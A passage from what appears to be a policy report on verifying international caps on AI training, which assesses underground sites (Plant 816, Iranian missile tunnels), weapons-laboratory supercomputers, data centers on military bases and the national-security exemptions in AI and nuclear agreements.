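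The figures below come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials and from OSC's *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010), a US government translation of Chinese television reports.

| | Plant 816 | The 100 MW example |
|---|---|---|
| Rock removed | 1.51 million m³ | 160,000 m³ for the rooms |
| Floor area | 104,000 m² | 20,000 m² |
| Tunnels | 21 km | Depends on the site |
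| Overburden | About 150 m over key areas | 76 m in the earlier calculation |
| Heat to remove | 500–600 MW, never produced | 100 MW |
| Construction workforce | More than 60,000 in total | Far smaller with modern machines |

The designers chose a mountain beside the Wu River. bne IntelliNews' *Project 816* describes a plan to divert river water through the plant to cool the reactor, and Atlas Obscura's *816 Underground Nuclear Plant* mentions channels inside for pumping the water up. Removing 600 MW of heat would take about 29 m³ of water a second if the water warmed by 5 K, though a reactor can discharge much hotter water and so use less. The Wu is large, and at an assumed flow of 1,500 m³ a second, the reactor would have warmed it by only about 0.1 K after mixing.

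Crews began work in February 1967, but the extremely hard rock slowed them. As fear of a Soviet attack grew, Beijing gave priority to a surface plant at Guangyuan, in Sichuan province. Construction there began in October 1969, and the reactor reached full power in October 1974. It had the same design power as the underground one and used river water for cooling. At 816, more than 20,000 soldiers dug around the clock for eight years. Smithsonian Magazine reports at least 70 deaths. The government suspended the project in 1982 and ended it in 1984, with about 85% of the civil engineering complete and more than 60% of the equipment installed.

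*China's Historical Plutonium Production* attributes the cancellation to delays in building underground. The panel's history also mentions a decision in the early 1980s to shift the nuclear industry towards civilian work. The two explanations are compatible, because 816 could have run for years before the policy changed if its builders had worked as fast as those at Guangyuan.

Slow digging would be less of an obstacle to a smaller project. If the soldiers removed the 1.51 million m³ in their eight years, they averaged about 190,000 m³ a year. At that rate, digging the example's rooms would take ten months, or about 15 months if the television figure counts loose, broken rock. Modern machines should dig faster with far fewer people.

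Two other Chinese plans to put reactors in caves also failed, though some construction went ahead. Under Project 820, military engineers dug a cave near Beijing 20 metres wide, 30 metres high and more than 100 metres long. The planners had hoped to spend 100,000 yuan and supply electricity to Tiananmen Square by July 1970. They spent about 200 million yuan and abandoned the project by 1979 without a working reactor. For Plant 827, in Hubei province, builders had completed a railway, a 97 km road and a freight depot by about 1973, but the reactors were still at the design stage when the project ended around 1982.

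These failures show that a finished cavern is poor evidence of a finished plant, but the engineering is possible. The Soviet Union ran plutonium reactors inside a mountain near Krasnoyarsk for decades, using water from the Yenisei River for cooling.

816 is an impressive but incomplete example of secrecy. Outside specialists knew of two Chinese plutonium complexes, at Jiuquan and Guangyuan. *Project 816* (Podvig, 2010) says the third, 816, became public only when China opened it to tourists in 2010, though the panel reports that China had declassified it in 2002. A local driver quoted in *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing's Mountains* (Zheng, 2022) said he had known nothing about it before then. The builders swore lifelong secrecy, and most reportedly didn't know what they were building. A large construction workforce therefore doesn't guarantee a public leak, although the engineers who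 run an AI cluster would know much more about its purpose than soldiers digging a tunnel.

Foreign intelligence services may have known about 816 without announcing it. The site had a 150-metre chimney on top of the mountain, although fog often covered the area. More importantly, the reactor never ran, so it released no warm water for a sensor to detect. A working Chinese plant was easier to confirm. In December 1964, infrared sensors on an American U-2 spy plane showed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was operating.

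### Iran's missile bases under attack

By the time of the fighting in 2025 and 2026, American and Israeli forces already knew where most of Iran's underground missile bases were, according to analysts quoted in To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities*. The forces found the bases from roads, entrances and surface buildings, but this took years.

Counts of Iran's missile bases agree fairly well. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ, Israel phá huỷ lối vào 'thành phố tên lửa' ngầm* reports CNN's satellite analysis of 32 bases, most of them deep in mountains. *U.S.-Israeli Strikes Expose Scale of Iran’s Missile Infrastructure*, from the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, counts about ten large "missile cities" and at least 17 other bases. Estimates of the number of ballistic missiles inside vary much more, from 2,500 to 6,000. The bases are therefore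 weak evidence that Iran could hide a site's location, but better evidence that it could hide what a known site contains.

Israel's attacks on launchers during the twelve-day war of June 2025 had already exposed a weakness in this design. Iran had thousands of missiles but only a few hundred launch vehicles, which had to leave the tunnels to fire. In 2026, American and Israeli aircraft waited above known bases and struck the launchers as they came out. They also bombed at least 77% of the 107 tunnel entrances that CNN analyzed. The US military said Iranian missile launches fell by 86% in four days.

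Most of the damage to the tunnel entrances was temporary. Construction machines were working at one entrance north of Isfahan less than 48 hours after a strike. By May, Iran had reopened 50 of the 69 entrances hit at 18 sites, according to Gulf News' *Analysis of satellite images suggests Tehran has reopened most tunnel entrances*. L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* reports that crews used simple equipment such as bulldozers and dump trucks. An American official quoted by Ynet said that when sites in granite mountains were bombed, they were often buried but not destroyed.

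Work continued through the autumn. *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) describes new construction at an airbase with underground hangars. *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports signs of digging at two missile sites in November. Iran's ability to dig may depend partly on imports. European companies sold it tunnel-boring machines for civilian projects, and Vujanovic (2026) asks in *Iran's 'missile cities'* whether the military used them too. If it did, sales and spare-parts records could help analysts estimate how quickly Iran can dig.

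Missiles can sit behind a blocked entrance for weeks and still work. Accelerators might survive just as well, but a training run can't continue without power and cooling. A bulldozer can clear rubble in days, but replacing a large power transformer can take more than a year. Iran's quick repairs are therefore strong evidence that it can dig under pressure, but not that it could keep a large cluster running.

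### Why missile tunnels aren't ready for data centers

A missile tunnel must be wide enough for a truck and have lighting, fresh air and perhaps a workshop. Its electrical load is probably below 1 MW. A 100 MW data center would need more than 100 times as much power, along with transformers and cooling equipment that a missile base doesn't need.

A tunnel's long, narrow shape is also awkward. The example needs 20,000 m² of floor, which would fill 3.3 km of a tunnel 6 metres wide. The racks' share alone would fill 1.3 km, far beyond the reach of the short optical cables described earlier. Longer-range cables would solve this at added cost. Water is another problem in old tunnels, and it covered the floor of the lowest part of 816 when a Chinese television reporter visited.

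The openings set a tighter limit if the site relies on air cooling. The 1,100 m² of intake and exhaust calculated earlier for the example works out at 11 m² per megawatt, so

$$P_{\text{air}} \approx \frac{A}{11}$$

where $P_{\text{air}}$ is the heat in megawatts that air can remove and $A$ is the total area of the openings in square metres. CNN's 107 entrances at 32 bases work out at about 3.3 per base. If each is the size of those at Pickaxe Mountain, 48 m², an average base has 160 m² of opening and could lose about 15 MW. Reaching 100 MW would take several times as many openings, a water supply or large cooling towers, all of which an analyst could look for.

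Plant 816 comes closer to having enough openings for air cooling. One entrance is nearly 7 metres wide and 12 to 13 metres high, and thirteen openings of that size would be enough to cool the example with air. Our China Story's *World's largest underground nuclear plant in China's Chongqing* lists 19 openings, but they vary in size and include ventilation shafts and drains. The plant's planned river cooling is a better reason to think the site could handle the heat.

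Existing tunnels are much more suitable for a 10 MW data center. Air cooling would need only 110 m² of opening, which is less than the combined area of three portals the size of those at Pickaxe Mountain. The state would still have to install liquid cooling for dense racks and a far larger power supply than a missile store needs, but it might not have to change the mountain's outward appearance much.

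### Scoring the three states

The scores below are judgements about the 100 MW example, which would use about 0.88 TWh of electricity a year. The electricity shares are based on rough recent figures for national generation of 25 TWh a year in North Korea, 380 TWh in Iran and 10,000 TWh in China.

| State | Digging | Keeping the location secret | Continuous power and cooling | Obtaining advanced chips |
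|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | High: a very large number of military tunnels | Medium: outsiders have mapped many sites but often don't know their purpose | Low: the example would use 3.5% of the country's electricity | Low: sanctions and no advanced chip industry |
| China | High: 816 alone had five times the example's floor area | Medium: 816 stayed out of public view for decades but never ran | High: less than 0.01% of national electricity, and many large rivers | High: Chinese companies design and make AI chips |
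| Iran | High: large bases and quick repairs | Low: foreign militaries had located most missile bases | Medium: 0.2% of national electricity, but frequent shortages | Low: sanctions and no advanced chip industry |

A high score for digging can't make up for a low score for power or chips, because the cluster needs all three. Secrecy is a partial exception, since a state could put the cluster in a known bunker and hide only what the bunker is used for.

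North Korea's low score for power is fairly certain. Its grid suffers frequent blackouts, and a steady 100 MW load would take electricity from cities or factories. The country could build a dedicated dam or power station, but that would be another large project visible in satellite images. Dividing the cluster among twenty tunnels would make each power supply less noticeable, but the total power needed would not fall.

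Chips are the main obstacle for both North Korea and Iran. Each would have to get about 8,750 eight-chip servers from dealers or smugglers. The chips would cost $2.1 billion, which is about 7% of North Korea's annual national income if that income is around $30 billion. Enough untraced chips may be in circulation, but nobody has shown that either country could collect so many.

A 10 MW cluster is more realistic for both. It would need a tenth as many chips as the 100 MW example and 0.35% of North Korea's electricity. Even a site that small could seriously violate a strict agreement, so a low score for the larger cluster offers only limited reassurance.

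China's chip score is high even without imported Nvidia chips. A 100 MW site filled with the Huawei chips that Epoch AI believes are in use in Inner Mongolia could finish $10^{25}$ operations in about five days. The campus there has more than twice that site's computing capacity. Of the three states, only China has clearly shown that it can dig the space, power it and fill it with chips. The evidence is weakest on secrecy, because there is no public case of China running a large underground heat source without other governments noticing.

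### Old tunnels with new equipment

Reusing a tunnel could save the state most of the digging, and the analyst would lose the spoil heap as a clue. The Project 820 cave is at least 60,000 m³, enough for roughly 22 to 50 MW of computing at the volumes per megawatt found earlier. Plant 816 has far more room than the example needs.

Nothing suggests that 816 houses computers. China Bound's *816 Project* lists the complex's opening hours and a 65-yuan admission price. But in 2010 less than a tenth of the complex was open to visitors, and companies had already used parts of it for storage and fertiliser production. An inspector couldn't learn how the owner uses the rest by touring the public galleries.

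The site would still need a 100 MW supply and several cubic metres of cooling water a second. A factory next to the mountain might explain both a high-voltage line and a warm outfall, so an analyst would have to compare the electricity use with the factory's output and find out when its main transformers arrived. If production had fallen while the electricity supply grew, the tunnels would deserve an inspection even if there were no freshly dug rock outside.

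Analysts could also use this to sort through old tunnels, starting with those near both a high-voltage line and a river or lake, then looking for new equipment or heat. If, for illustration, only one in fifty of North Korea's 2,500 mapped sites had both nearby, the list would shrink to 50, few enough for regular high-resolution thermal images. The filter would miss a tunnel with its own power plant and would be much less useful for clusters of a few megawatts.

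## Judging supercomputers at weapons laboratories and other closed sites

For decades, weapons laboratories have had good reasons to use a lot of power, so a new high-voltage line would be less suspicious there than at an abandoned tunnel. Their supercomputers are often public knowledge. An analyst therefore has to work out how much AI training such a machine could do, and whether anyone outside the site could tell if it were doing any.

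### What is public about El Capitan and Venado

El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, uses it to model how the weapons would behave, because the United States no longer tests them. El Capitan mainly runs classified work, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*, while a sister machine, Tuolumne, handles unclassified research.

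A surprising amount about El Capitan is public, given its job. A specialist's reference page, *El Capitan*, lists 44,544 AMD MI300A accelerators in 87 cabinets and a peak draw of 34.8 MW. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives 29.7 MW during its benchmark. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reports that the power comes from the local grid, although the laboratory had to bring more of it to the building.

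The machine covers only about 700 m², according to *Aires Tide Designed with AI, Supercomputers, and 3D Printing*. That is 8 m² per cabinet, the same allowance used for racks in the earlier 100 MW example. But each cabinet draws up to 400 kW, four times as much as a rack in that example, so an analyst who knew only the size of the room would have estimated the machine's power draw at about 9 MW.

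How much AI work El Capitan does is harder to establish. When the machine opened, its maker, HPE (2024), promised AI-driven research, both classified and unclassified, while a deputy director told Axios that the laboratory was still exploring what role AI would play. Since then, engineers have used AI on El Capitan and a second machine, Venado, to design Aires Tide, a hypersonic test vehicle that flew in May 2026. None of these statements gives the share of El Capitan's time that goes to AI, or how much of that is training.

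Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is much smaller. It has 2,560 Nvidia superchips with one H100-generation accelerator each and 920 with none, according to the laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos*. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, uses the same superchips and draws 15.8 MW for 4.8 million processor cores. At that ratio, Venado's 481,440 cores would draw about 1.6 MW.

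Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in early 2025, and by August the machine was running OpenAI's reasoning models, according to NNSA (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identifies the model as o3 and adds that researchers at all the NNSA's laboratories share the machine. OpenAI had trained o3 elsewhere, and using a finished model takes far less computing than training one. But outsiders can't see how researchers use this leading commercial model on Venado.

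NNSA (2026) announced that two larger machines, Mission and Vision, will follow at Los Alamos on Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. In *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Bennet (2026) gives the dates as 2027 and 2028 and reports that the same hardware will handle both simulation and AI agents.

### The NSA in Utah and at Oak Ridge

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, publishes much less. Press reports from the construction of its Utah Data Center, on a National Guard base south of Salt Lake City, gave a design load of 65 MW and about 9,300 m² of computer halls. That much power could run about 45,000 H100s, which would roughly match El Capitan's AI capacity. This is an upper limit, because the reports mostly describe the site as a place to store and search intercepted data.

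The NSA tried to keep the site's water bills secret, arguing that someone could use them to work out its computing power. In 2014 a Utah records committee ordered the local city to release them. The NSA's argument was sound, but the method gives only a rough estimate. A data center cooled by evaporation needs about 48 m³ of water a day per megawatt, by the earlier estimate for the 100 MW example. Press reports put the site's expected demand at 1.7 million gallons (6,400 m³) a day, which would imply about 130 MW, twice the design load.

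The journalist James Bamford reported in 2012 that the NSA ran a secret supercomputing programme on the campus of the Energy Department's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He described plans for a much larger building that would need 200 MW of electricity and 60,000 tons of cooling. The two figures are consistent, since a ton of cooling capacity removes about 3.5 kW of heat, or about 211 MW for the whole building. The NSA hasn't published what it actually built. The open laboratory next door has a large power supply of its own, so an unusual load at Oak Ridge would be hard to attribute.

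### How long El Capitan would need for a training run

The time for a training run is

$$t = \frac{C}{N\,p\,u}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in the run, $N$ the number of accelerators, $p$ the peak rate of each and $u$ the fraction of that peak they sustain. An MI300A has almost the same 16-bit peak as an H100, about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so El Capitan counts as roughly 44,500 H100e. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume a sustained fraction of 40%, as the earlier calculations did.

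On those figures, El Capitan would finish a run of $10^{25}$ operations in six and a half days. Berg and Ho estimate that training GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which El Capitan would finish in two weeks. They estimate that xAI's Grok 3 took about $4 \times 10^{26}$, which would take El Capitan eight and a half months. The table compares El Capitan with Venado, the 100 MW example and the two largest AI data centers that Epoch AI listed in November 2026.

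| Site | Power | H100e | Time for $10^{25}$ operations | Time for $10^{27}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | About 1.6 MW | 2,560 | 16 weeks | 31 years |
| El Capitan | 30–35 MW | 44,500 | 6.5 days | 21 months |
| The 100 MW example, with H100s | 100 MW | 70,000 | 4 days | 14 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 8.5 hours | 5 weeks |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 6 hours | 4 weeks |

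El Capitan would probably do somewhat worse than this. Its network gives each accelerator 200 gigabits per second, half of what a standard H100 server provides. Each node also holds four accelerators instead of eight, so more traffic has to leave the node. If El Capitan sustained only 20% of its peak, its times would double.

Estimating El Capitan's computing capacity from its power alone would instead give too low a figure. At 700 H100s per megawatt, the figure used for the example, its 34.8 MW would correspond to about 24,000 H100e, little more than half the real number. If the owner has published an accelerator count, that is a much better basis for the estimate.

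El Capitan is small by the AI industry's standards, and Colossus 2 alone has 25 times its computing capacity. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a total of 15.8 million H100e, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, and El Capitan would add 0.3% to that. Berg and Ho estimate that an all-out American project could assemble 27 million H100e drawing 7.4 GW. That is about 600 times El Capitan's computing capacity and more than any weapons laboratory could house.

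Under a strict agreement, though, El Capitan would be a serious problem. It would pass the lowest proposed cap, $10^{24}$ operations, in 16 hours. Reaching the highest, $10^{27}$, would take the whole machine 21 months, during which the weapons programme would have to do without its main computer. Such systems typically last five years, according to The Next Platform, a supercomputing news site, so the run would take up more than a third of that time. An agreement that shut down or capped the commercial campuses would also make El Capitan more important, because it would then be competing with much smaller machines.

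### China's unlisted machines

The TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners run its benchmark, Linpack, and send in the result. In 2021 China didn't submit OceanLight, at the national supercomputing center in Wuxi, or Tianhe-3, at the one in Tianjin, though the two would have taken first and second place. Both reached an exaflop, or $10^{18}$ operations per second, before any American machine did.

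According to The Next Platform, the benchmark results came in March 2021, and by April its reporters had heard about them off the record from a contact at a well-known Chinese facility. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised abroad. The reporters could not confirm the story until late October.

Scientists were also publishing work done on the machines. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* reports that China entered both OceanLight and Tianhe-3 for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing. A Chinese paper from October 2021, *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, describes OceanLight's processor in detail and a calculation that used 107,520 of them, with 41.9 million cores in total. In November David Kahaner, who founded the Asian Technology Information Program,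 presented sustained speeds of 1.05 exaflops for OceanLight and 1.3 for Tianhe-3. He had learned the Tianhe-3 figure only two days earlier, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*.

A co-founder of the TOP500 said in 2022 that the performance of China's new supercomputers "remains a mystery", because nobody had submitted a benchmark run. South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* also quotes a Chinese scientist who blamed "trade frictions" with the United States for the lack of submissions. That is plausible, since in April 2021 Washington restricted several of the laboratories and suppliers involved. Specialists told The Next Platform that China may also have wanted to avoid taking first place and soon losing it to an American machine.

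Kahaner also reported plans for a third machine, a 2-exaflop system due in Shenzhen in 2022. It seems to have arrived late and with different processors. In June 2026 a Shenzhen machine called LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place, at 2.2 exaflops and 42 MW. It was China's first new listing in three years, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The November edition, TOP500 (2026), noted that China had reported no other big system, so OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing from the list.

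Outsiders learned most of this from people and papers. Both centers were at known addresses, so nobody had to find the buildings, and the scientists wanted credit for their work. A government that put a secret AI cluster on a weapons base could forbid publication altogether, and would have a stronger reason to. The Chinese machines are therefore fairly good evidence that news of a large computer leaks when hundreds of proud engineers work on it, but much weaker evidence about a small team under military secrecy.

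The leaked speeds were also a poor guide to AI capability. Each OceanLight processor can move 307 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, while an H100 can move about 3,350. All 107,520 processors together therefore have the memory bandwidth of fewer than 10,000 H100s. LineShine is also weak at AI work. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* explains that it runs only 3.6 times faster in lower-precision arithmetic, largely because it has no accelerators. Its low-precision benchmark score is 7.9 exaflops. If it could train a model at that full rate, it would match about 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak. LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, is therefore less than half as capable as El Capitan for AI training.

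### Telling a weapons simulation from a training run

These machines differ because weapons simulations and AI training need different numerical precision. A weapons simulation divides an object into millions or billions of small cells and calculates how they change over many tiny time steps. Rounding errors can build up from step to step, so programmers usually store each number in 64 bits, which keeps about 16 significant digits. AI training makes a long series of small, noisy adjustments to a model and works with 16 bits or even 8 per number.

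Modern accelerators are far faster at low precision. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge's open laboratory, does 0.317 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 20 exaflops in 8-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. Its 8-bit rate is about 63 times higher. A weapons laboratory that bought large numbers of chips with weak 64-bit performance would probably be planning AI work. Buying chips with strong 64-bit performance wouldn't rule out AI work, because some accelerators, such as El Capitan's, are strong at both.

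| | Weapons simulation | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Mostly 64-bit | Mostly 16-bit or 8-bit |
| Network traffic | Many short messages, mostly between neighbouring parts of the object | Large blocks of results that all the accelerators combine |
| Use of time | Many jobs from many users, from minutes to weeks | One job on the same accelerators for weeks or months |
| Power | High during a job, with irregular changes as jobs start and end | High, with a regular rhythm that continues for the whole run |

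A supercomputer's network is only limited evidence of whether the machine is meant for simulation or AI training. Simulation depends most on the delay of each message and training on the total volume of data, but a large machine needs a fast network for either. This is why Los Alamos can plan to run both on one system.

Computing time is a better indicator. Lux's operators allocate about 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one server running for an hour. Half of these go to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. Spread over 500-odd nodes, the total comes to about 7,000 hours each, or 80% of the year. When a machine is this heavily booked, a job that displaces all the others leaves traces. For example, if El Capitan trained a model for six and a half days without a break, researchers at three laboratories would lose their turns and might wonder why.

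The level of power a supercomputer draws wouldn't reveal a training run. El Capitan drew about 30 MW, some 86% of its peak, during one Linpack run of an hour and three quarters, and a heavy simulation or a training run could draw about the same. The regular power swings described earlier are more promising, but large simulations also advance in steps and pause to exchange data and save their progress. The published comparisons with smelters, steel mills and ordinary data centers don't show whether an analyst could tell a training run from a simulation.

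A host could also train more slowly on part of the machine. A tenth of El Capitan would finish $10^{25}$ operations in 65 days. The run would draw about 3 MW of a load that already rises and falls as other jobs start and stop. Researchers would barely notice the missing capacity, and an analyst with a meter at the substation would have to pick out the run's weak pattern of power use from dozens of others.

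Power meter readings can at least set a ceiling on how much AI training a supercomputer could have done. Running continuously for 30 days at 40% of its peak, El Capitan could perform $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ training operations. If the laboratory could show inspectors that 90% of the month's computing went to weapons work, the remaining 10% would still allow $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly five times the lowest proposed cap. At that monthly rate, reaching a cap of $10^{27}$ would take 18 years. Power readings might therefore be enough to check a weapons laboratory under a loose agreement, but under a strict one, inspectors would have to see job records or counters inside the machine, both of which are classified.

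### Commercial data centers on American bases

Closed sites hold only a small share of the world's AI computing today, but American policy could change that. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers and to find land for them, including on military bases. The Air Force then offered companies about 3,100 acres (12.5 km²) on five bases. SlashGear's *These Five US Air Force Bases May Soon Be Home* reports that any data center there had to draw at least 100 MW, the size of the example used here. The data centers were not meant directly for military use.

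The Army has gone furthest. In March 2026 it conditionally chose two companies to build and run very large commercial data centers. U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* gives the details:

- Carlyle, an investment firm, would use about 1,384 acres (5.6 km²) at Fort Bliss, Texas, with first operation in fiscal year 2027.
- CyrusOne, a data center company, would use about 1,201 acres (4.9 km²) at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, with first operation in fiscal year 2029.

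The Army gets access to computing power in return for the land, as Task & Purpose reports in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*. Mother Jones cites local reporting that the Texas site alone could need more electricity than the city of El Paso.

On 19 November 2026 the Army issued a request for proposals covering nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Companies must offer a power plant and may add a data center. The Army prefers proposals with both. The plant must be able to start supplying the base within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days.

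The Army's preferences for the data centers themselves matter more to an AI agreement. Its first preference is for hardened, physically isolated campuses built to intelligence-agency standards for Top Secret work, and its second is for large AI and supercomputing facilities, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). In both cases the developer has to find its own customers, because the Army doesn't commit to buying any of the capacity. A company could therefore build a data center to intelligence-agency standards on an Army base and rent it to any customer who qualifies.

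The Army has disclosed these projects publicly. It has published maps and acreages, runs site tours and requires an environmental review before it signs a lease. TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* reports that the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky is offering 358 acres with a 69 kV line across them. At that voltage, 100 MW would need about 840 amperes per conductor. Foreign analysts could estimate the capacity fairly well by watching the construction and counting the cooling fans on the roofs, as Epoch AI does elsewhere. Learning who uses the capacity would be harder. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* reports that federal jurisdiction may also limit what state and local regulators can demand at some of the nine sites.

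How much this matters depends on the wording of any national security exemption. If an agreement exempted military sites by location, a commercial campus at Fort Bliss could be exempt too. A campus the size of Colossus 2 would have 25 times the capacity of El Capitan, or about 7% of the total capacity at the sites Epoch AI tracks. If the agreement exempted military activities instead, the host would have to show which halls were used for military work, and this could change whenever a customer moved in or out. Other states could also move their own commercial clusters onto bases.

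It is too early to say how large these campuses will be. The 2025 offers had mixed results, partly because developers were wary of federal leasing rules and base security. Both of the Army's selections still depended on lease negotiations when it announced them. Representative Rashida Tlaib proposed banning AI data centers on federal land, but Republicans rejected her amendment to a defence spending bill. Commercial customers and investors would know about the capacity, so outsiders would have more people to learn from than they do with a weapons laboratory.

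If classified halls, commercial halls and the base share one power plant, a meter at its output measures only their combined load, which could make it difficult to separate the commercial part later. Separate buildings with their own supply lines and meters would let the owner report the commercial part without exposing the rest, and they would cost much less to include in the design now than to add after the first tenants arrive.

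## Getting access when national-security sites are exempt

Separate meters help only if somebody outside the host government may read them, and a national-security exemption can remove that right. A state with such an exemption doesn't need to hide its data center. It could put the 100 MW example in an ordinary hall on an army base, with cooling towers on the roof and a 132 kV line running through the fence. Other states could count the cooling fans and estimate the site's power use to within a factor of two, but the host could truthfully reply that the site is military and the agreement doesn't cover it.

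An exemption also makes a refusal to allow inspection much weaker evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of suspected sites hold undeclared clusters. If 90% of guilty hosts and 10% of innocent ones refuse an inspection, a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 5% to 32%. If an exemption lets hosts refuse without penalty, and every guilty host and 90% of innocent ones do so, a refusal raises the chance only to 5.5%.

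### What the existing texts exempt

No international agreement yet caps AI training, so the nearest models are two European texts on AI and two nuclear ones.

*Article 2*(3) of the EU AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a company runs them. Systems outside the EU market are also excluded if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, but the military exclusion still has the wording that Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, quoted from the original.

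The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, so the EU AI Act still covers a system that an army shares with a hospital. Verfassungsblog predicts problems at a different boundary, between national security and ordinary public security such as policing. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion for defence partly because public international law already governs defence. Another paragraph of Article 2 may matter more for a hidden training run, because it excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market. Even without the military exclusion, the Act might never apply to a model that a government trained on a base and kept secret.

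The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a convention on AI with two exclusions. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defence unconditionally: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Commission (2025) attributes the defence exclusion to the organisation's founding statute, which leaves defence out of its work.

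Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", but that phrase seems to fit Article 3(4) better. Both exemptions cover an AI system's whole life, which a Council of Europe explanatory report (2024) describes as running from planning and design to retirement. An AI agreement that copied this wording would therefore exempt military training runs as well as military use. The convention itself has no inspectors and no list of data centers, so its exemptions hide little that outsiders would otherwise see.

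The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, is much more precise. Paragraph 14, in the copy that FAS hosts, covers nuclear material that a state wants to use for a military purpose other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine. The procedure has several steps:

- The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it breaks no other promise and that the material won't go into a nuclear weapon.
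- The two sides agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and of any exports.
- Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to these arrangements, but it doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. For decades no state used the paragraph. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have since opened talks with the IAEA on such arrangements.

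The United States has by far the broadest exclusion. As one of the five states the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, it had no duty to accept inspections. It volunteered, partly to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Its Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access, lets it exclude anything that would expose activities "with direct national security significance" or related locations and information. The State Department's commentary, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), says the United States has "sole discretion" over what qualifies. It adds that some excluded activities will be at civil nuclear sites, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

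U.S. law makes the national-security exemption mandatory. *Protection of certain information*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars any declaration or inspection of current or former Defense or Energy Department sites of direct national-security significance. Another section bars declaring any information about activities of such significance. Under a defence procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, officials assess the security risk when a contractor must report its work, so the exclusion can also apply to military work in a private building. By contrast, the standard protocol for states without nuclear weapons gives inspectors short-notice access and lets them take environmental samples at any location, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

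| Text | Who decides what is exempt | What drops out of view | What outsiders still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Member states, subject to the EU's courts | AI systems with only military, defence or security uses | Systems that also have a civilian use |
| Council of Europe convention, Articles 3(2) and 3(4) | Each party | Security activities at every stage, and all national defence | Nothing about particular sites |
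| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14 | The state, after agreeing procedures with the IAEA | Inspection of the material during military use | Total quantity, composition and exports |
| US Additional Protocol, Article 1.b | The United States alone | Sites, activities and information | Whatever the United States chooses to declare |

The American exclusion is a poor model for an AI agreement. It does little damage to the nuclear treaty because the treaty doesn't forbid the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the exclusion has no American violation to hide. An agreement that capped training in both the United States and China would limit the same governments that held the exemption, so the exemption could hide violations. Paragraph 14 is a better starting point because it at least requires the state to report how much material inspectors can't see.

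### How inspectors reached sensitive sites before

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no exemption for military sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention.

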